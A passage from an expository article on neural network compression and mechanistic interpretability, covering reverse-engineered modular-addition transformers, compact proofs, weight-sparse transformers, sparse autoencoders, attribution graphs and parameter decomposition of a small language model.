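A network with 3.3 million weights still played the video game BeamRider very well when compressed by a factor of about 3,500. On a task where a simulated cheetah learns to run, compression by a factor of 4.9 gave nearly the same performance as full training, and greater compression made it only modestly worse.

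Such ratios depend heavily on how oversized the original network was. The length of the final description is more informative. It was about 2,000 numbers for the digits (at 94%), 15,000 for the photographs and fewer than 1,000 for BeamRider. Some capable networks therefore have short descriptions, at least for simple tasks. But the procedure searches for networks that compress well, so it doesn't show that an ordinary trained network can be compressed as much. The small network also gets its information from the same training examples, and the objective, learning rule and architecture alone would not supply it.

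The experiments give some support to Zador's view of innate behaviour. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a full list of the connections in the human cortex would be five to six orders of magnitude longer than the genome, whereas their best result was a reduction of three and a half orders of magnitude. They expect larger networks to compress further, because the labels that identify units get longer only slowly as units are added. Labels of 10 binary digits distinguish 1,024 units, and 34 digits are enough for the 10 billion neurons of the cortex. Nobody has yet shown that a network of that size would work well when generated this way.

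If compression extracts general wiring rules, these should help with new tasks, and sometimes they did. Shuvaev and colleagues took the first layer of a compressed CIFAR-10 network and trained the rest to read house numbers. The network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when the first layer came from an uncompressed network. The simulated cheetah often learned to slide on its back or chin under ordinary training, but the compressed versions ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. However, the rules from handwritten digits did not help with recognising clothes, and the last two layers of the CIFAR-10 network slowed learning on house numbers.

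### Shorter without being clearer

The smallest of the digit-generating networks has 613 weights, which would fit on little more than a page. Nobody could tell from reading them how the large network recognises a 7, or even that they have anything to do with digits. Lillicrap and Kording similarly noted in 2019 that even networks for this easy task don't readily compress into a form people can read.

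Compressing a network doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand, partly because compression methods save bits, and the number of bits isn't what makes a network hard to follow. Quantisation shortens the file but leaves every connection in place, so tracing a calculation takes as many steps as before. When RoBERTa is fine-tuned in a random subspace, each of the 200 trained numbers shifts all 335 million weights at once, so none of the 200 has a function that a person could name. A distilled network may be simpler to study, but an explanation of how it works might not be true of the original.

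The published compression figures may also be far from the true minimum. For example, pruning would reveal no structure in AlexNet's pseudorandom starting weights, even though a short program can generate them. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that companies already have better methods than the published ones, because halving the memory a model needs can double the work it does on the same hardware. They also point out that in most tests, researchers try to preserve everything a model learned, including much memorised text. Someone who needs only one ability might be able to discard much more.

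For someone trying to understand a network, the number of connections involved in each answer may matter more than the file size. Some researchers therefore train networks with mostly zero weights to make them readable.

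## Small networks that have been fully reverse-engineered

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone could describe a capable trained network in a form that people can read and use. Researchers now have such descriptions for a few small networks, each trained on one well-defined task. They worked out the method each network uses, wrote it down and tested their description by altering the network.

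### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add any two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. Its layer sizes imply about 227,000 weights. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. It soon memorised those answers but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it learned to answer the others too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

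The network turns numbers into waves. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k sets the frequency of the wave. The network relies on five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and does the following for each of them:

1. The embedding, the table that gives each number its starting activity, replaces a with cos(wa) and sin(wa). These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It does the same for b.

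2. The attention heads and a layer of 512 hidden units multiply these values together to find the angle of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the output weights calculate

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The network adds up the five results for each c and picks the c with the highest total.

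Every wave peaks at 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from the wrong ones, because some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. With five waves of equal strength, the correct answer to 100 + 50 scores 5, while the highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, score about 2.6.

| Description | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 227,000 × 32 bits | about 900 KB |
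| Table of all answers | 12,769 × 7 bits | about 11 KB |
| Wave formula with its five frequencies | one line of Python | under 100 bytes |
| "(a+b)%113" | 9 characters | 9 bytes |

The shortest entry gives the right answers but describes a method the network doesn't use. The wave formula describes the network's actual method and is still thousands of times shorter than the weights. But nobody could recover the weights from it, because it doesn't specify which hidden unit does what. It is therefore evidence that a readable description exists, but little evidence about whether the weights themselves have a short description.

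Every correct method gives the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues looked inside the network to check whether it uses this one. The weights from the hidden units to the answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of the total by size left over. When they removed everything from the hidden units' activity except the ten matching directions, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (4.73). Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss significantly, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%.

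The account is less complete for individual hidden units. A simple formula in a single frequency describes 433 of the 512 units well, but the other 79 don't fit such a formula as closely. Replacing the 433 with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

Knowing the five frequencies also helped Nanda and colleagues understand how the network learned. They measured how well earlier versions of the network performed with only those frequencies, and how much worse they performed without them. The wave method took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still seemed only to be memorising. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, then removed most of the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never generalised on this task. The training recipe therefore explains why the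 network stopped relying on memorised answers, but researchers could see this only after working out the mechanism.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) repeats the experiment with only two or three allowed values per weight. The networks learned similar wave-based methods, but these were harder to identify with the same analysis because the results were noisier.

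### Two methods with the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that not all networks trained on modular addition use this method, which they call the Clock. They trained networks to add modulo 59, and in some they replaced attention with a constant, so it could no longer multiply two inputs together. These networks still placed the numbers on circles and got every answer right, but they used a different method, which the paper calls the Pizza.

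A clock face, with 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°, shows the difference. The Clock method adds the angles to get 390°, or 30°, which is the position of 1. The Pizza method instead takes the point halfway between 10 and 3, inside the circle. This point lies on the line through the centre from 15° to 195°, as do the midpoints of 8 and 5 and of 11 and 2, which also add up to 1 on the clock. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is nearest to. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

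The Pizza method has a weakness. The midpoint of 7 and 1 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the answers are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but the signal is weak for pairs that are nearly opposite. The two methods therefore give different scores to an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

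Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. When they kept a single circle in one of the constant-attention networks, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 33% of the answers right with one circle and 91% with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be nearly opposite on another.

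Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention and the width of the network. Networks tended to learn the Clock when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak, with a fairly clear border that moved as the networks got wider. Both settings are part of the architecture, so the recipe does influence the method. But they report that the starting weights can also change it, and some networks seem to mix the two methods. All of the networks in this comparison scored 100%, so the test results could not have revealed a second method. People who knew the recipe had also overlooked it until they examined the networks.

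A large share of the networks may use neither method. Zhong and colleagues tested whether the networks arranged the numbers in a circle, and 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, so some of the networks that failed may have used a nearly circular arrangement. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study. *Progress measures for grokking* covers one of several methods, though it is often cited as a complete solution of the task. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says that fully understanding how transformers do modular addition is still difficult, particularly in theory.

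### Writing the weights without training

Lillicrap and Kording judge a description useful if someone could use it to write a strong network directly. The description of networks trained on modular addition nearly meets this standard. Zhong and colleagues give a version of the Pizza method that uses only sums, absolute values and fixed multiples, so an engineer could turn it into weights by hand.

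*Curve Circuits* (2021) applies the test to part of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Some of its units respond to curves at particular angles. The network detects a curve by combining simpler detectors from earlier layers, since a curve is a series of short edges, each tilted slightly from the one before. After studying these connections, one of the researchers wrote a small Python program that set the weights of several hundred units across five layers without copying the originals. The artificial curve detectors responded much like the learned ones across a range of sizes and angles, but they handled colours and textures less well.

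These curve detectors are a small piece of an image classifier, and they show that a description of a visual feature can be precise enough to build a detector from. But curves are among the most regular things in a photograph. A hand-written dog detector would be much better evidence against the comparison with Go, and we can't tell from the curve result how long the description of a dog detector would have to be.

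*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that automates the step from a trained network to a program. MIPS looks for a way to represent the internal states of a small recurrent network as whole numbers. Such a representation turns the network into a finite state machine, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them. MIPS then searches for a short formula that reproduces the rules and writes it as Python code. For example, if a network adds two binary numbers digit by digit and its states fall into two groups, "carry" and "no carry", then an eight-row table contains all the rules, and a short logical formula can replace the table.

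MIPS produced working programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, writing code without access to the networks, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't. Since MIPS uses no human code, its programs must have come from the networks. It failed on almost half the tasks, though every task has a known algorithm. Some of those failures could be due to MIPS's search rather than the networks.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has set a similar test for language models. He wants a sketch of Python code that could talk and that he could write himself, without any training. It needn't match GPT-4 in every detail. He compares himself to a seventeenth-century scholar looking at a modern car, who needs to learn how an engine works before a list of every plate and cable would be useful. Nobody has written such a program yet, and other researchers replied that an illuminating sketch may not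 exist. One guessed that even a tiny model that writes children's stories would turn into tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code.

### Proofs that measure an explanation

A readable explanation may leave out much of what a network does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured how much by turning explanations into mathematical proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain level. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy or both.

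Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a different seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. All of the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

A proof that uses no explanation of the network requires running it on all 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. Other proofs use the explanation to cover many inputs at once. For example, the order of the four numbers barely affects the network's output, so a proof doesn't have to check every order separately. But wherever the explanation is incomplete, the proof requires worst-case assumptions.

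| What the proof uses | Operations needed to check it | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: tries every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on size | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a better way of adding two terms | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Splitting the network into its paths makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Understanding that one part of a sum hardly varies let Gross and colleagues double the guarantee without making the proof noticeably longer (last two rows). They also found that among short proofs based on the same simplification, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simplification more closely.

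Even so, a guarantee of 70% is far below the true accuracy. Part of the gap comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the many small deviations from the simple method in the weights. In practice these don't add up to much, but a proof must allow for the possibility that they do. When the researchers simplified each weight matrix separately, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a network whose main method fits in one sentence can still contain something that has no short description, much as Lillicrap and Kording expected of whole networks.

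A low guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is wrong, because the guarantee also depends on how hard it is to rule out unlikely combinations of errors. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which would make the test less strict but perhaps closer to what people usually mean by understanding.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however it was produced. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross says this use has become his main interest because proofs about large models are so hard to obtain. He says nonlinear operations seem so far to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. His test networks had no layer of nonlinear hidden units, so they avoided much of this difficulty.

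Gross also disagrees with Bushnaq about the baseline for judging an explanation's length. Bushnaq's blueprint with every plate and cable corresponds to a full list of the weights. Gross argues that the right baseline is the trace of running the network on all the data, with every arithmetic operation written out. The 2-million-operation proof is far shorter than that trace, even though the network has only about 8,300 weights. For a language model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens of data, the trace would contain about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so a proof of a billion steps would be 40 billion times shorter.

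This baseline suits someone who wants a guarantee about everything a network does, because the list of weights doesn't provide one until someone runs the network. It is less useful for judging whether people can read an explanation, because a person can't follow a proof of a billion steps even if the trace is much longer.

### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code in a way that made them easier to study. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

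They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with the activity of every other part of the model fixed at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

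The clearest circuit determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One hidden unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text. This task uses nine of the 41 connections between these components and the rest of the model.

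Another circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that this method must fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as a single bracket in 20 tokens. The full model made this mistake on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the list also misled the sparse model. The researchers predicted these errors from the mechanism before running the model on the examples, which meets the standard that Gao and Ganguli took from Feynman.

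The researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. Even so, the bracket circuit was far less isolated than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the simple account have another 1,217. A researcher who didn't know the task in advance would have trouble finding the circuit.

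The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping them readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones. They hope to use the circuits to learn what to look for in ordinary models. In one early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into an ordinary model's activity, which made the ordinary model much more likely to output a single quotation mark rather than a double one.

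*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. How readable a network is therefore depends partly on how engineers train it, which Lillicrap and Kording don't take into account when they argue from the complexity of the world. At present, though, making networks more readable also makes them much less capable.

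### Several explanations for one network

Small networks also let researchers check whether an explanation is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer on every input.

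They also started from possible algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. To test whether the network follows either algorithm, the researchers set one of the algorithm's intermediate steps to the value it would have on another input, made the matching change in the hidden units, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still agreed. Both algorithms passed, and 159 ways of matching their steps to the hidden units produced no disagreements.

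The count of 85 probably overstates the problem, because two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count separately. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because it shows that two incompatible explanations can pass the same demanding test of faithfulness. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so many explanations can fit it. A harder task rules out more of them, but a larger network also has more places to look for a match. The Clock and the Pizza also give the same answers, but Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart by measuring how the scores vary with the inputs.

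Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works, so having several does no harm. Someone who wants to know how the network actually computes its answer needs stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree. A single usable description would disprove Lillicrap and Kording's claim that no readable description exists, but a researcher who finds one should be cautious about calling it the method the network uses.

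### Tasks with short solutions

Most of these successes are on tasks that people already knew how to solve. The data for modular addition come from a formula, so the argument that networks are hard to compress because the world is complicated does not apply there. Mathematicians also already knew the trigonometric identities that the network uses. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other kinds of modular arithmetic are harder to analyse exactly, because not every operation has such an algorithm. Lillicrap and Kording had already accepted that people can understand a network that plays tic-tac-toe.

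The results still show that training can produce a readable method even when the objective doesn't reward readability. Nothing in the objective required the modular addition network to use waves. The Pizza method was new to the researchers who found it, so people can learn unfamiliar methods from trained weights as well as recognise ones they already know.

The curve detectors and the sparse transformers are better evidence about ordinary networks because they were trained on photographs and real code. But the sparse transformers' tasks were simple by design, and even among these, the number of connections between a circuit's main components and the rest of the model rises from 41 for quotation marks to 283 for brackets. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think researchers may need automated tools to understand them.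 They also allow that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Lillicrap and Kording believe this is true of Go.

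## Breaking language models into features and parameter components

Engineers don't normally train language models to be readable, and a single hidden unit might respond to legal citations, Korean text and closing brackets. Researchers who want to explain such a model first have to find better parts than hidden units to describe it with. Some look for these parts in the model's activity and others in its weights, and the two groups want short descriptions of different things.

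### More features than dimensions

In a layer of width 4,096, the model's activity at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. Interpretability researchers usually assume that each feature is a direction in this 4,096-dimensional space, and that the activity is the sum of the directions of the features present. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right angles. A model can therefore represent many more features than the layer has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls this superposition and describes it in small networks trained on artificial features.

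The overlaps cause interference. Two random directions in this space overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Suppose every active feature has a strength of 1. Measuring the activity along one feature's direction also picks up about 1/64 from each other active feature, with random signs. If 50 others are active, this noise comes to about √50/64, or 0.11, which is small next to a signal of 1. If 2,000 are active, it comes to about 0.7, and the measurement is nearly useless. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at a time.

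According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), features that are common, important or need high precision tend to get cleaner directions, while rare features can share directions with less harm to the model's performance. If so, the many rare patterns that worried Lillicrap and Kording would be the hardest part of a model to separate.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also shows that a network can compute with packed features, at least for simple operations such as taking an absolute value. It suggests that ordinary networks are in some sense noisy simulations of much larger networks in which few units are active at once. The larger network would be easier to follow because its features wouldn't interfere, but it would take more space to write down.

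### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It has a dictionary of features, each with its own direction, and it rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few of them. Given the activity x, the standard version computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z contains the strength of every feature in the dictionary, and most of its entries should be zero. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, b_pre and b_enc are constants set by training, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

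‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, and a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer of them. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so they work out what each one represents after training, mostly by looking at the text that activates it.

The penalty on z favours weak features as well as few features, so it pushes every strength below its proper value. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest strengths, setting the rest to zero. They also reduced the number of dead features, which never become active. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in a dictionary could be dead, but only 7% were in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4.

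### What the dictionary makes shorter

For a layer of width 4,096, a dictionary of a million features needs an encoder and a decoder with 4,096 × 1,000,000 weights each, or about 8.2 billion in total. A typical feed-forward block of that width has 16,384 hidden units and 2 × 4,096 × 16,384 weights, or about 134 million. The dictionary therefore has about 60 times as many weights as the block whose output it helps to describe.

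The count for a single token goes the other way. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give an approximate upper limit on the bits needed to send one token's features:

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

Here L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. Identifying one feature out of a million takes about 20 bits. At 8 bits per strength, 50 active features take 50 × (8 + 20) = 1,400 bits.

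| | Original | With a million-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at one token | 32,768 bits at 8 bits a number (65,536 at 16) | about 1,400 bits |
| Numbers to store once | 134 million in the feed-forward block | 8.2 billion |

So the description of each input gets shorter while the description of the whole gets longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their count because it is sent only once, while the bits needed for the features grow with the amount of text. This is reasonable for sending data, because the receiver needs only the decoder. At 8 bits a number, the decoder takes up about 33 billion bits, and saving about 31,000 bits per token makes up for that after roughly a million tokens. But a person who has to learn the dictionary would need an explanation of each feature, and even at ten words each, a million explanations would fill a hundred books of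 100,000 words.

The comparison also assumes that the receiver doesn't have the model. A receiver who has it can recompute the activity exactly from the text, which takes about 16 bits per token to send with a vocabulary of 50,000, so 1,400 bits is a poor compression in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity. Its advantage is that a person might be able to read it, because the active features contribute separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this property independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a reader would have to learn what every combination of features means.

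### Choosing the size of the dictionary

Sparsity alone is a poor basis for choosing a dictionary's size. The sparsest possible dictionary has an entry for every text the model might read, so it can describe the model's activity on any text perfectly with one feature, but it doesn't show how the model organises that activity.

Description length penalises a dictionary with an entry for every text of 128 tokens, because naming one entry out of so many takes many bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways of describing the activity of GPT-2, at 7 bits a number. The 768 raw values take 5,376 bits per token. A published dictionary of 25,000 features, with 65 active at a time, takes 1,405. For the dictionary of texts, they report 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,000. The 25,000-feature dictionary gives the shortest description with either figure, although it doesn't reconstruct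 the activity exactly.

The same approach helps with feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrow ones. Suppose properties A and B each occur in 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one feature for each, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three features are always sparser, because a token with both properties activates one feature instead of two. But if A and B are independent, the two features take 0.938 bits per token on average to encode and the three take 0.954, so splitting is wasteful. If A and B occur together in 8% of tokens, the three features need only 0.685 bits, and it makes sense to treat "both" as its own feature.

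Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to choose among dictionaries that reconstructed images of handwritten digits equally well. The narrowest dictionaries broke the digits into small fragments, and the widest contained whole digits much like the training images. The dictionary with the shortest description contained strokes that several digits share, and a person might describe the digits the same way. The result is encouraging, but the images were simple, and they didn't repeat the experiment on a language model.

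The approach is older than language models. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) proposed code length as an objective way to set the size and sparsity of a dictionary. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalizes each dictionary entry in use, in addition to the active features and the remaining error. A measure that includes the dictionary is closer to what a human reader faces than one that leaves it out.

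### How much of the model survives

A short description is of little use if it leaves out most of what the model does. To test how much an autoencoder leaves out, researchers replace a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.

The usual way of reporting the result made it look better than it was, because it compared the reconstruction with erasing the layer's activity. Erasing the activity ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, erasing the layer's activity raises it to 12, and substituting the reconstruction raises it only to 2.5. The reconstruction then "recovers" 95% of the loss. The GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% by this measure.

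The researchers preferred to measure the dictionary's error by how much computation it would take to train a model to the same loss. With the 16-million-feature dictionary in place at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. This suggests that the dictionary failed to capture much of what distinguishes a very good model from a fairly good one. It doesn't mean that 90% of the model's features were missing, because the last improvements in loss take a large share of the computation.

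Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active features. Some of the error may be impossible to remove this way, because their curves fit better if they level off above zero. They suggest that the activity may contain other kinds of structure or unstructured noise.

The labels that people give to features can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature, found by an earlier team, that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" scored well in that team's test because it covers every case in which the feature is active, and the test put little weight on the many other cases it covers in which the feature is inactive. Narrower features make such mistakes easier, so a larger dictionary could seem more understandable than it is.

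### Tracing an answer through the features

A dictionary for one layer shows what the model represents there but not how the model computed it. To follow a computation, researchers use transcoders, which take the input of a feed-forward block and predict its output using a few active features. A cross-layer transcoder can also write to all later layers. Replacing all the feed-forward blocks with transcoders gives a replacement model, whose features can take the place of the original hidden units.

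In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used such a replacement model to draw attribution graphs. For a given prompt, they ran the original model and kept its attention pattern, the record of which tokens drew on which others. They also added back the transcoders' errors so that the output stayed the same. With these held fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight. The researchers drew a node for every active feature and an arrow for every influence, then removed the weak ones. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, the graph can show a path from "Dallas" through a group of Texas features to "Austin". The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

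An attribution graph is much shorter than the model because it covers one prompt and leaves out weak influences. It also isn't a working program, because nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The graph records how strongly one node influenced another on that prompt, but not what would have happened if the first node had been twice as strong. Because the basic method keeps the attention pattern fixed, it also can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas", though later work has extended the graphs to attention.

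Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether transcoders work in the same way as the parts they replace. They replaced all the feed-forward blocks in a small four-layer language model at once. Each transcoder can receive either the original model's activity or the activity as altered by the earlier transcoders. If it had learned what its block does, switching between the two should make only a modest difference. But transcoders trained on the final output did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those that received the original activity in training raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when they also received it in testing, and by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received the altered activity instead. Those trained with the altered activity raised the loss by about 1.6 to 2.2 when they received the original activity.

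Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on altered activity had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Together they gave roughly the right answer, but by a different method from the model's. Transcoders trained separately on single layers were less fragile, though combining them still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99.

### Splitting the weights

Features and transcoders describe the results of a model's computation. A different approach divides up the weights that carry it out. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for shorter-acting parts that add up to it, each a list of the same length. They call their method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), and it has three aims:

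- The parts must add up to the original weights. The paper calls this faithfulness, though it concerns only the weights.
- The network should need as few parts as possible to process any one input.
- Each part should be as simple as possible, involving few layers and few independent directions within them.

The reasoning behind these aims is that a network doesn't use all its knowledge at once. Suppose one part of the weights, perhaps spread over several layers, stores the fact that the sky is blue. Removing this part should change the network's answer to a question about the sky but not its answer to one about multiplication. APD estimates how much each part contributes to the output for a given input, runs the network with only the few parts that contribute most, and adjusts all the parts so that this reduced network gives the original answer. Other terms in the objective keep the sum of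 the parts close to the original weights and penalise complicated parts.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored features in superposition, one computed more functions than it had hidden units, and one spread its computations over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors. It required too much computation to use on a language model, because every part was as large as the whole network.

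### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues made the approach practical with a method called adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). They used it on the same four-layer language model, which has 67 million weights. They decomposed the 28 million weights in 24 matrices, but not the other 39 million or so, which are in the table that turns tokens into activity and back.

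VPD writes each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each piece, or subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix. It measures how much of the direction V is in its input and writes that amount of the direction U to its output. A 768 × 3,072 feed-forward matrix holds about 2.4 million numbers, while one of its subcomponents needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that are in superposition. An extra term holds the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents.

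A second network then estimates the importance g of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed). During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a factor

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r lies between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength whatever r is. If g is 0, it can take any strength, and the model's output should stay the same. Other terms in the objective keep g low, so that few subcomponents count as needed, and discourage subcomponents that are active for unrelated reasons.

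The choice of r matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the unneeded subcomponents together would count both as unneeded. Removing only one changes the quantity by 5, which reveals the mistake. There are too many combinations to try, so VPD chooses some values of r at random and uses gradient ascent to search for others that do the most damage. The word "adversarial" refers to the gradient ascent search.

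The test also rules out a decomposition that only memorises the data. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training example, each giving the right output for that example alone. It would look extremely sparse, because each example would need only one piece, but it would have nothing to do with how the model works. VPD can add the unneeded pieces back at any strength, which would spoil the output if the pieces were invented.

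Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to 38,912 subcomponents. It used 9,972, and an average of 205 of them, about 2%, were needed at each token. Many had a recognisable role. One in the second layer's attention was active on "it", another on words such as "and", "or" and "but", and others on newlines or on the titles of scientific papers. Most of the attention subcomponents were spread over several attention heads. In the second layer, for example, one pair produced attention to the previous few tokens in every head that showed this behaviour, which researchers would usually attribute to a single head.

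### How faithful the pieces are

With all subcomponents at full strength, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. This difference is equivalent to losing about 18% of the training computation, so the measure is sensitive to small changes in loss. With unneeded subcomponents at random strengths, the model did only as well as the original had after 27% of its training. With only the needed subcomponents, it did as well as the original had after 8% to 12%, depending on the threshold.

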